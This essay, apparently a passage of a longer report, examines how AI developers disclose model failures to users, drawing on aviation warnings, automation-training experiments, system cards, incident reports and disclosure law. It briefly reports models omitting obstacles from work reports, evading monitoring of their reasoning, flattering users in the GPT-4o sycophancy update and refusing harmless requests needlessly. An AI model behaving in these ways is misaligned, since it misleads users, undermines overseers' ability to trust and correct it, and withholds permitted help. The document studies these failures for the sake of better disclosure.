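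Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, and the FAA eventually replaced the warning with repairs. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), it proposed to supersede the 2018 directive because "final corrective action is necessary". The final rule, also titled *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, required new flight control software, new display software, rerouted wiring, a test of the angle-of-attack sensors and revised crew procedures. Each aircraft also had to make a test flight before it returned to service.

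Even a very good warning may be inadequate. Suppose a fault appears on one flight in a million, and crews who have read the warning recover nine times out of ten. In ten million flights, the fault will appear about ten times and cause about one crash. A 90% success rate would be excellent for an AI's error list, but an airline can't accept it when each failed recovery kills everyone on board. When failures are that severe and the publisher can fix the fault, a list is useful mainly until the fix arrives.

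### Being told about failures and practising them

The Ethiopian crew's difficulties suggest that reading about a failure is poor preparation for handling one. But the warning's effect can't be separated from the effects of everything else that happened on the flight. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) isolated the difference between being told that an automated system can fail and experiencing its failures in training.

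They recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. The system keeps the cabin air breathable, but valves leak or block and sensors break. An automated aid raises an alarm when something breaks, then offers a diagnosis and recommends a repair. An operator makes an *omission error* by missing a fault when the aid raises no alarm, and a *commission error* by following a wrong diagnosis. Both are forms of overreliance, but avoiding the first requires watching the system when nothing seems wrong, while avoiding the second requires checking the evidence after an alarm.

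The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and were all told that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half, the told group, the aid then handled all ten training faults correctly. For the others, the practised group, it failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten. The experimenter told everyone how many faults they had found, so the practised group couldn't overlook these failures.

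The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes while also recording readings every minute and responding to a symbol on the screen. Fourteen faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Told group | Practised group |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute when the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
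| Overlooked the first missing alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missing alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The practised group watched the system more closely and was much better at catching the first missing alarm. The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had only about ten people, but a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01). The told group had nearly caught up by the second missing alarm, apparently because they had learned from one real failure what they hadn't learned from the warning.

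The told group had good reason to think that failures were rare, so it would be unfair to conclude that they simply ignored good advice. They had heard that the aid could fail but not how often, and by the tenth fault they had seen it handle 19 in a row. If the aid had had a one-in-five chance of missing each fault, the rate in the practised group's training, the chance of such a run would have been about 1.4%. The practised group had learned both a rough failure rate and what a missing alarm looked like, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A third group told "the aid misses about one fault in five" would have shown how much of the benefit a specific written entry could provide.

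Practice with missing alarms didn't help students catch the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them followed it, and the proportion was nearly equal in both groups. Both groups had also checked the earlier diagnoses equally thoroughly, looking at about 60% of the relevant readings on average. The students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

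About a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They may have misread the readings or paid them too little attention. Because people can check and still miss an error, a test of an error list that measures only whether they check will overstate how many errors they catch.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, tried the opposite training. The aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice but never missed an alarm. Participants who had experienced these failures later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it might fail, but they didn't watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing. In each experiment, then, practice with one kind of failure made participants more careful about that kind but not about the other.

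This specificity is partly helpful. The students with the spacecraft lost confidence in one function of the aid without rejecting the other, whereas people in Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment lowered their estimates of an AI on subjects where they had already underrated it. This may have been easier for the students because an alarm and a diagnosis are visibly different, while a chatbot's answers on two subjects look alike. But the training protects people only against the kinds of failure it includes. Bahner and colleagues conclude that users need to experience failures of all the system's main functions.

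Training also has limits. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that people watch automated systems less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, that both experts and beginners do this, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. It also reports that training and instructions can't prevent omission and commission errors when people use imperfect aids. The spacecraft experiment is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Practice cut the rate of the first omission error from 80% to 18%, but about one in five practised students still overlooked each missing alarm.

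The told group received a general warning, like the line under a chatbot's text box. Information about *when* automation is less reliable would be closer to a list of known failures. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) studied this kind of information in a flight-like task in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*. Such information could help more than a general warning because an operator with several jobs can't watch one instrument all the time, but may be able to watch it closely for the ten minutes in which it is likely to fail.

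The spacecraft experiment tested participants straight after training, so finding out how long the benefit of practice lasts would require another test weeks later. Drivers in Beggiato and colleagues' study tended to forget limits of their cruise control that they never encountered, and operators may likewise lose the habit of checking if the aid works perfectly for months.

### What pilots have and most AI users lack

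Airline pilots train for years, and reading notices is part of their job. They all know the abbreviations in the San Francisco notice, which would baffle most passengers. Most people who consult a chatbot have no comparable training, so even a short technical description of its failures may be hard for them to apply.

Pilots also have a duty to read notices and discuss them. Air Canada required its crews to review the notices before an arrival and to brief each other on anything that could threaten the flight. Its reminder card for these briefings gave notices as an example of such a threat. This duty didn't prevent the flight 759 incident, because the crew's briefing left out the closure. Still, it gives a pilot two or three chances to notice an entry, and a colleague who may remember what she has forgotten. An AI user typically works alone and can start without opening any document.

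Airlines train pilots repeatedly, and simulators let them practise failures that are too dangerous or too rare to meet in ordinary flying. The 737 MAX shows what can happen when pilots learn about a new failure only from text. Chatbot users encounter real failures constantly, but these give them poor training because most of the errors aren't obvious. In the spacecraft experiment, the group that practised improved after failures that an experimenter had made sure they noticed. A short exercise with planted errors and immediate feedback could help AI users in the same way, and Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light experiment hints that practice with feedback may help even without written descriptions.

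Aviation also has ways to discover unlisted failures. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a national database, and independent investigators can question the crew, study the flight recorders and publish what they find. Pilots may still fail to report mistakes that nobody else noticed, and investigators didn't get the voice recording from the Air Canada flight because the captain reported the incident late and understated it. But this process is far more thorough than relying on users to complain, as newspapers did in Maier's study, where they missed most of their errors.

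Finally, a regulator can order a fix. The FAA could make every American operator of the 737 MAX change its manual within three days, and later install new software and pass a test before the aircraft flew again. It doesn't always act so quickly, as the long delay over taxiway alarms shows, and it didn't ground the 737 MAX after the first crash. An AI user who reads about a failure usually has to wait until the developer chooses to fix it.

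Despite these differences, an AI's error list can be worthwhile without meeting aviation's standard. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date of a battle has plenty of time to look it up, with no alarms sounding, and a mistake may do her no harm. The comparison is more worrying for AI tools that act quickly or that people use for decisions they can't reverse. If trained pilots might overlook a warning or struggle to carry it out, a similar warning is unlikely to be enough for an untrained user of these tools, however accurate it is.

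## What AI developers publish and what the law asks of them

Airline pilots receive warnings as part of their job, but someone who wants to know where a chatbot fails has to search several kinds of documents, most of which the developer wrote for other readers.

A **model card** is a short description of a model, with headings for its purpose, training and limitations. Large developers publish a much longer version, the **system card**, when they release an important model. They also keep help pages and release notes, which tell ordinary users what has changed. After a serious failure, a developer may publish a **post-incident report** explaining what happened and why. In principle, a system card can combine an error-rate report with a known-failure list. A post-incident report is like a very long entry in a corrections log.

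### Blank sections in model cards

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, but many people leave out parts of the model card, the document that describes the model. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) found that people filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. This isn't very surprising, because people who have trained a model already know how they did it but need to do extra work to find out where it fails.

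Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding the cards was moderately correlated with an increase in weekly downloads, which suggests that some people look at a card when they choose a model. But a card could attract them just by looking thorough, so this doesn't show that anyone read about the limitations or used the model more carefully. The people who look at cards are also mostly developers, and someone who uses the finished app may never learn which model it contains.

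### Failures in recent system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is over 70 pages long. The section on hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, starts on page 19 and is less than two pages long. About 28 pages cover whether overseers can monitor the model's behaviour, for instance by reading its reasoning.

The only subsection on hallucinations is called "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has one with the same title. Testing a new model on cases that users flagged is a sensible way to find out whether it repeats old mistakes. But like a newspaper's corrections log, this kind of test leaves out the errors that nobody noticed. The error rate on these cases is probably also higher than in ordinary use, so a user can't apply it to her own questions.

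OpenAI has published broader error rates for older models. According to Aigazine, OpenAI found that about 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025, were wrong, and that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The figures for GPT-5.1 Thinking were 1.5% and 8.8%. The test used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real conversations, and another AI model with web access graded the responses.

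One in 125 of GPT-5.2's claims is wrong, and one in 17 of its responses contains a major error. A reader who sees only the first figure could think the model much more reliable than a reader who sees only the second. Much of the difference arises because a response usually makes several claims. If each of seven claims has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 5.5%. The figure for responses matters more to someone who acts on whole answers.

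To decide which answers to check, she needs descriptions of particular failures, which neither figure provides. Recent cards contain some. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary of their weaknesses. The version of GPT-6.2 for everyday chat came out shortly afterwards, and Geekweek's Polish news article *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* describes its test results.

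Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 dates from September. Anthropic has since released a more capable model but still recommended starting with Opus 5.5 for most work, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*.

| Model | Error rate or weakness | Could a user recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Major error in 5.8% of responses | No, because the figure applies to every response |
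| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work | She can recognise a report, but not what is missing from it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests | No |
| GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT | Slightly more needless refusals of difficult requests | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Slightly more harmful responses than Opus 5, mainly about illegal substances | Only if she knows the subject |
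| Claude Opus 5.5 | When working as an agent, refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested | An honest user wouldn't encounter it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Security filters that block some harmless requests | Yes |

The two failures that users can easily recognise are both refusals. They are annoying, but they don't lead anyone to accept a wrong answer.

The entry about omitted obstacles is the most useful for someone deciding what to check. For example, if a programmer asks the model to repair some software, she may get a report that the repair is finished, with no mention that the model couldn't run the tests. Nothing in the report looks wrong, but if she knows about this weakness, she can ask to see the test results whenever she gets a report that a job is finished. In the summary, OpenAI only compares the new models with the old one, so she can't tell from the summary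 alone whether this happens in one report in ten or one in a thousand, which she needs to know to decide whether the extra checking is worth her time.

Anthropic's summary is also mostly comparisons with earlier models. These help a company decide whether to upgrade, but they are hard to interpret for someone who never used the earlier model. The summary begins with risks from biological weapons, automated AI research and hacking, which Anthropic assesses under its own safety policy and compliance framework. Regulators and safety researchers have good reasons to want that information, but it is of little use to a person checking a tax calculation.

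Even the blogger thezvi, who regularly reviews these cards, writes that he did his best to skip the many things that have to be there "in case something goes wrong" but look just as expected.

### An update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. In its *Model Release Notes* for that day, OpenAI wrote that the model was now "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality" (Neowin, 2025).

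The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI wrote in its full post-incident report, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. In one stage of training, a model learns to give more of the kinds of responses that receive high scores. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

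OpenAI's checks before releasing the update did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other test results generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A developer can't rely on complaints to reveal that its chatbot praises bad ideas. Unlike a newspaper reader who finds her name misspelled, a user whose bad idea is praised may press thumbs-up instead of asking for a correction.

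By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first mentioned the problem in its release notes on Tuesday and published the full report on Friday 2 May.

OpenAI had already withdrawn the update when the release notes described the failure, so users had no new answers from it to check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, mentions that people can use custom instructions to change how ChatGPT behaves. That could have helped someone who noticed the flattery while it was happening, but it was no help with advice people had already received. A user whom ChatGPT had encouraged to quit her job that weekend could still have reconsidered, and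 the published dates would have helped her find the conversation. OpenAI didn't suggest in either account that users revisit such advice.

OpenAI said it would explain known limitations whenever it announced an incremental update to ChatGPT. In the release notes up to August 2026, only two entries since then have a heading for limitations, both from June 2025.

One of them is close to ideal because it warned of errors anyone would recognise, in which ChatGPT's voice mode occasionally produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. The other mostly listed features that the o3-pro model lacked, such as image generation. From October 2025 to May 2026, OpenAI published notes on six updates to its Instant models, which are meant for everyday chat. The notes described improvements but did not list any known types of error.

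OpenAI does disclose faults in some of these notes, but only as it reduces them. In March 2026, for example, it announced that an update would cut down on "teaser-style phrasing", such as telling users they would never believe what came next. Users of the previous version would have benefited from knowing this earlier.

OpenAI may often have had nothing definite to list. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it said that measuring and communicating changes in a model's behaviour in detail was still a research problem. The sycophancy incident supports this, since OpenAI discovered the failure only after release. But that difficulty can't explain why OpenAI didn't mention the teasers, which it must have known about while working on the update to reduce them.

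### Three faults in Claude

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traces the complaints to three faults in the equipment and software that run the models.

| Fault | Main models and dates | What a user might have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | Worse answers, with no distinctive sign |
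| Corrupted text | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious errors in code |
| The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, from late August to early September | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time |

Anthropic had already reported a problem that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025). On 9 September, 35 days after the misrouting began, it disclosed the misrouted requests and the fault in Haiku on its status page (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025).

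In that notice, Anthropic wrote that the misrouting had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Sonnet 4. The share was 0.8% at first, but a change in how Anthropic distributed requests raised it to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because people send many requests. Even if the rate had stayed at 0.8% and each request had been independent, someone who sent 45 requests would have had about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. In fact, the requests weren't independent, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a much worse experience than average.

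The notice also described the problem as resolved. Anthropic had deployed a fix on 4 September, but later reported that it didn't finish rolling it out on its own platform until 16 September. A user who read the notice on the 9th and got another bad answer on the 10th would have had reason to look for some other cause.

Users who knew about the faults in August could have partly protected themselves by starting a new conversation, trying the prompt again, or reaching Claude through Amazon's service, where misrouting peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. The same steps could still have helped in early September, while some requests were going to the wrong servers, but anyone who read on September 9 that the problem was over had no reason to take them. By the time Anthropic published its full report on September 17, it had fixed nearly everything, and users mainly needed to recheck old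 work. The dates in the report help with this, since a programmer can find the code that Sonnet 4 wrote for her at the end of August. But Anthropic didn't offer her a way to look up whether her own requests had gone to the wrong server.

Anthropic was slow to warn users mainly because it didn't know what was wrong. Its tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users saw different symptoms, and some saw none. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Those controls are valuable, but they may leave a developer dependent on users to report the failures it later publishes.

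### A notice that most users didn't act on

In a later incident, users did hear about a change at once. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. In the first, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium so that Claude would spend less time thinking before it answered. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, and users could reverse it with a single command.

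When people complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible control. Most users still kept the medium setting. Some may have preferred faster answers and others may have ignored the notices, but we can't tell how many were in each group. On 7 April, Anthropic restored the high setting for everyone, which helped people whether or not they had read the notices.

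The second change would have been very useful in a known-failure list. From 26 March, if a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, a bug made Claude repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive. A user could have avoided this by starting a new session after a long break. But Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and it had fixed the bug by the time it published this explanation.

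The third change was an instruction to write shorter responses, which Anthropic introduced on 16 April and withdrew four days later. Anthropic's initial tests found no harm, but one test in a broader set showed a 3% drop in performance. One user would struggle to notice a decline of that size. If Claude completed 77% of tasks instead of 80%, the user would need to compare roughly 2,900 tasks from before the change with 2,900 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

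Some users do have that much data. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, steps where the model runs a program or opens a file. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's report doesn't confirm everything she claimed, but InfoQ judged that the symptoms she described closely matched those in the report. A heavy user with good records can therefore discover a failure that the developer's own tests missed, and other users could benefit if the developer published it quickly.

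### Disclosure duties in the European Union

OpenAI and Anthropic chose how much to tell users about these incidents. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets minimum standards for disclosure and reserves the most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants and AI used as a safety component in some medical devices.

Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to supply instructions for use. Under Articles 13 and 15, these must state the system's expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 also requires them to describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, any circumstances that may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. In effect, the instructions must include an error-rate report and a list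 of known failures.

The Act requires the provider to make this information clear to *deployers*, meaning organisations and professionals who use an AI system, but not people who use one for personal purposes. If a company buys software to rank job applicants, it receives the instructions, and the recruiter who reads the rankings depends on her employer to pass on what matters. However, the Act also requires deployers to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence and training, a less extensive version of what airlines do for pilots.

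These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a developer must give companies that build products with its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists what the developer must provide at a minimum, including the tasks the model is meant for, the formats it accepts, its licence and information about its training data. The annex has no item for error rates or types of failure, so a developer has to cover these under the general duty to explain limitations. The document is meant for other companies, and the article gives members of the public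 who use a chatbot no right to see it.

### The American rule on clinical software

A US health department rule finalised around the start of 2024 brings the information closer to the person making the decision. If a developer of government-certified software for electronic health records supplies a predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, it must provide 31 pieces of information about that tool. These include known limitations, settings where the tool would be inappropriate, and measures of how well it performed in testing.

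The developer must describe all this in plain language and keep it up to date, and selected users at the hospital must be able to open it within the software. The software is a better place for a failure list than a developer's website. But a selected user might be the hospital's software manager, and a doctor with access still has to open the page, find the relevant limitation and recognise that it applies to her patient.

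The requirement took effect at the start of 2025. That December, the same department proposed removing it as part of a wider reduction in its rules for health software.

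## Writing and testing a failure list for one model

A developer that has to describe its model's limitations, or wants to, must still decide which failures to list and how to word them. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about travel. Its staff check 1,000 answers, picked at random, and find 100 errors. When they sort the answers by type of question, three types look like candidates for a list. (All the figures for this chatbot are invented.)

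Pattern A covers questions about times in two time zones, such as when to phone Madrid after landing in Tokyo. Pattern B covers prices and fees. Pattern C covers whether a traveller may bring a prescription medicine into a country. No answer belongs to more than one pattern.

### Choosing the entries

| | Answers | Errors | Error rate | Coverage | Error ratio | Coverage × error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
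| A: two time zones | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| B: prices and fees | 400 | 48 | 12% | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| C: medicines at the border | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 |
| Everything else | 545 | 18 | 3% | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In one method, Stringham and colleagues ranked groups of errors by multiplying coverage (a pattern's share of all the errors) by error ratio (its wrong answers divided by its right ones). Pattern A scores highest by a wide margin and clearly belongs on the list.

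B has the highest coverage but is too broad for a warning. Its error rate is barely above the chatbot's average of 10%, and a user who stopped trusting the chatbot on prices would give up 352 right answers to avoid 48 wrong ones. The staff should look for a narrower pattern inside it. For example, if 30 of the 48 errors were in 60 answers about refunds, refunds would have an error ratio of 1 and make a good entry.

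C has the opposite problem. Someone who asks five questions a day would ask about medicines only about once every 40 days, and covering all 100 errors would take 25 entries of this size, more than anyone would remember. Normally the company should leave C out, but a wrong answer about medicines could get a traveller arrested, while a wrong answer about time zones might only wake somebody up. If the company judges one error in C to be as bad as 50 in A, C's four errors do more harm than A's 30, and C should go at the top of the list. For a failure this serious, the company could also have the chatbot refuse the question and refer people to the country's embassy, which would protect users who never read the list.

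*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes frequent harmless errors, which make a model less reliable, from errors that make it dangerous. The people affected should judge how much weight to give each kind, and Stringham and colleagues recommend consulting them when setting the threshold for listing an error.

Five answers are also very little evidence. With four wrong out of five, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The pattern might be due to chance. If errors were scattered at random, software that searched 1,000 separate groups of five answers would have a 37% chance of finding at least one group with four or more errors. Before listing C, the staff should write perhaps 50 new questions about medicines and check the answers. They should retest A too. Its 30 errors in 50 answers are far too many to be chance,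 but a group picked because it looked bad will often do a little better on new questions.

If the company lists only A, the other 950 answers still contain 70 errors, an error rate of 7.4%. The company should state this rate in the list, because a reader might otherwise assume that everything except time zones is safe, when those answers are only slightly more reliable than the average for all answers.

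### How many more errors users catch

Suppose a travel agent gets 1,000 answers like those in the audit and has time to check 300 of them. If she picks them at random, she catches 30 errors. If she has the list, she can check all 50 answers about time zones and catch 30 errors. She can then check 250 of the remaining 950 answers at random and catch about 18 more, for a total of about 48.

B would also be useful to her, despite its low error ratio. If she spent those 250 checks on prices and fees, she would catch 30 errors instead of 18, because the chatbot is wrong 12% of the time there and only 4% on the answers outside A and B. So the company could suggest that people use spare checks on prices and fees, without telling them to avoid those answers.

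The list can also leave her worse off. She may fail to recognise some of the questions it describes, and she may check other answers less because they aren't on it. If she recognises a share *q* of the answers in A and checks a share *r* of all the others, then

*errors caught* = 30*q* + *r* × (100 − 30*q*)

If she recognises only 60% of A, she catches 18 errors there and leaves 82 among the other answers. To match the 30 errors she would have caught by checking at random, she has to find another 12, which means checking about 15% of the rest. If she checks less than that, she misses more errors than she did without the list.

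| Share of A recognised | Share of other answers she must check to catch 30 errors | Total checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50 |
| 80% | 8% | 116 |
| 60% | 15% | 172 |
| 40% | 20% | 220 |
| 20% | 26% | 263 |

At each of these break-even points she makes fewer than 300 checks, so the list at least saves her time. At 60% recognition she saves 128 checks. Someone in a hurry might accept a few more errors to save that many checks, provided she knows she is doing so. If she recognises 60% of A and still makes all 300 checks, she catches about 41 errors.

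People who check a lot of answers have the most to lose. At 60% recognition, a user who checks only the answers she recognizes from the entry will catch 18 errors. That is more than she caught before if she used to check fewer than 18% of answers at random.

### What the calculation assumes

These results depend on every check finding the error, but people sometimes check a wrong answer and still accept it. If checks miss the same proportion of errors everywhere, the travel agent catches fewer errors with or without the list, but the break-even points don't change. The list loses some of its advantage if time-zone errors are especially hard to spot. Even then, if checks find every error in the other answers they cover, a user who recognises all of A and makes 300 checks does better with the list unless her checks find fewer than about one in eight of the time-zone errors.

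The 30% figure for checking is harder to defend. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied real chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025. They looked at 368,644 cases in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied about it. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

That is close to 30%, but it measures something different. It includes people who asked the chatbot "Are you sure?", although the answer comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. It often misses people who looked the answer up elsewhere, because the records show only what people typed. It also leaves out everyone who read an answer and left. Another AI model sorted people's replies, and one person checked a sample of those it had labelled as checks or challenges, so we don't know how many checks or challenges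 the model missed.

Biswas and Lin also found that checks and challenges were concentrated in some conversations. An average near 30% may therefore include both people who question a lot and people who question almost nothing, and the list would affect them differently.

The calculation also assumes that the travel agent asks the same mix of questions as the audit. If 20% of her questions involve two time zones, instead of 5%, she should expect about 18% of all her answers to be wrong. If she never asks about time zones, she should expect 7.4%. She can work this out only if the company publishes an error rate for each type of question. A traveller with diabetes may ask about medicines before every trip, so pattern C would not be rare for him.

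### Wording an entry so that users recognise it

The break-even points show how much depends on people recognising failures. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) examined which kinds of failure people can learn to recognise. The thesis includes two studies first published with colleagues in 2019.

Online workers judged whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept the advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would break even on average. The correct labels were random, so nobody could get better at the task itself. Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, which Bansal calls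 its error boundary.

Workers scored higher when one short description covered all the errors, such as "red squares", than when they needed two, such as "red squares or small circles". Scores also fell as the objects gained more visible features. One worker, whose AI failed on small circles, first learned to distrust small red ones. Errors on small blue circles then surprised her, and she needed roughly half of the 100 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. She might have learned this sooner if a sentence had told her that the AI failed on small circles of any colour.

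In the hardest version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of one kind of object and 15% of the others. About half of the workers chose the better action in each round, and that share barely rose with practice. Workers steadily improved when Marvin made mistakes on only one kind of object.

The travel chatbot is more like the hard version of the game, since it gets 60% of time-zone questions wrong and 7.4% of the rest. Its users may never notice this pattern themselves, which is a good reason to publish it. But nobody in Bansal's game received a written list, so we can't tell from the game whether an entry would have worked. Each version also had only 25 workers, and Bansal removed the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spammers, which may have made the pattern look easier to learn than it is.

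Bansal advises developers to prefer models whose failures are simple to describe. Someone writing a list for an existing model can still choose the simplest useful description. Suppose the staff find that 27 of the 30 time-zone errors come from 32 questions where one place is on summer time and the answer falls on a different date. The model gets 84% of those questions wrong, but if users recognise only half of them, they catch about 14 errors. If a simpler entry covers all questions about two time zones and users recognise 90% of them, they catch 27 errors but make 29 more checks.

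An entry should also describe something users can see in the question. Stringham and colleagues scored software-generated descriptions, including two for the same school-maths skill, multiplying and dividing with fractions. The better one mentioned multiplication or division that mixes fractions with whole numbers, which a user can see. The other mentioned word problems that need "careful interpretation", and a user may not know whether a problem needs that until she has got it wrong. But the scores measured how well a description matched the known pattern, not how easily people could apply it.

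Users sometimes write better entries than researchers. In Cabrera and colleagues' bird task, one participant who hadn't seen the descriptions wrote that the AI was good at the main class of bird but might get the subclass wrong. That sentence covers both the wrens and the woodpeckers, and also states what the AI does well. Cabrera and colleagues suggest inviting users to report consistent failures and vote on one another's reports. The company would still have to test the popular reports, since users can be wrong about where a model fails.

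The travel company's list might read:

> We tested version 1 of the chatbot in June. It gave the wrong time in 30 of 50 answers to questions involving two time zones, such as "I land in Tokyo at 3 p.m. What time is that in Madrid?" You can check these answers with a world clock. This warning doesn't apply to questions about times in one place, such as how long you have between two trains in Madrid. The chatbot got 77 of 80 of these right. About 1 in 14 of the other answers we checked was wrong, and we have not found a simple way to tell which.

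The question about trains is a *near miss*, a case that resembles the listed failure but falls outside it. None of the experiments described so far tested near misses on their own, but Stringham and colleagues' participants applied entries to subjects the entries didn't cover, so there is a clear need for something like them. The harm from a false match depends on what the user does about it. If she checks 50 answers about times in one place, she finds about 2 errors, whereas 50 random checks outside A would find about 4. If she throws those answers away, she loses about 48 right ones.

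The near miss also gives readers a strength alongside the weakness. Like the "verified" labels on news headlines, a list of tested strengths might stop readers from assuming that anything unlisted is safe. Cabrera and colleagues propose describing what an AI does well, but they didn't test this. The company should describe strengths as narrowly as weaknesses. "Good with times in one place" is safer than "good at travel planning", which readers could apply to almost any question.

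The entry also tells the user how to check an answer, because chatbots often give her little to check it against. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of answers referred to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address.

### Showing the notice and practising with it

Many people will never open the list. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, describe a tool that predicted how cancer patients would fare and explained each prediction with a gallery of similar past patients. The doctors who helped build the tool loved the gallery, but the tool's wider audience neither used the gallery nor saw its value. Marai and colleagues compare this with their own lack of interest in how spam filters work, even when one fails. These are anecdotes from people who build such tools, but they suggest the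 company should put the warning next to the answer and keep it short.

The software, rather than the user, then has to recognise the cases. Suppose the company's software detects 90% of the questions about two time zones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 1,000 answers, it shows about 92 notices, roughly half of them on answers to other questions. Only about 33% of the flagged answers are wrong. The notice should give that figure rather than the 60% from the audit, or users will soon learn that the stated error rate is too high.

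Notices like this have had mixed results in experiments. Mozannar and colleagues' advice on exam questions and the pop-up for writers didn't help, but both appeared often, and the exam advice was sometimes plainly wrong. A notice that appears on 9% of answers and gives a quick way to check them has a better chance of helping.

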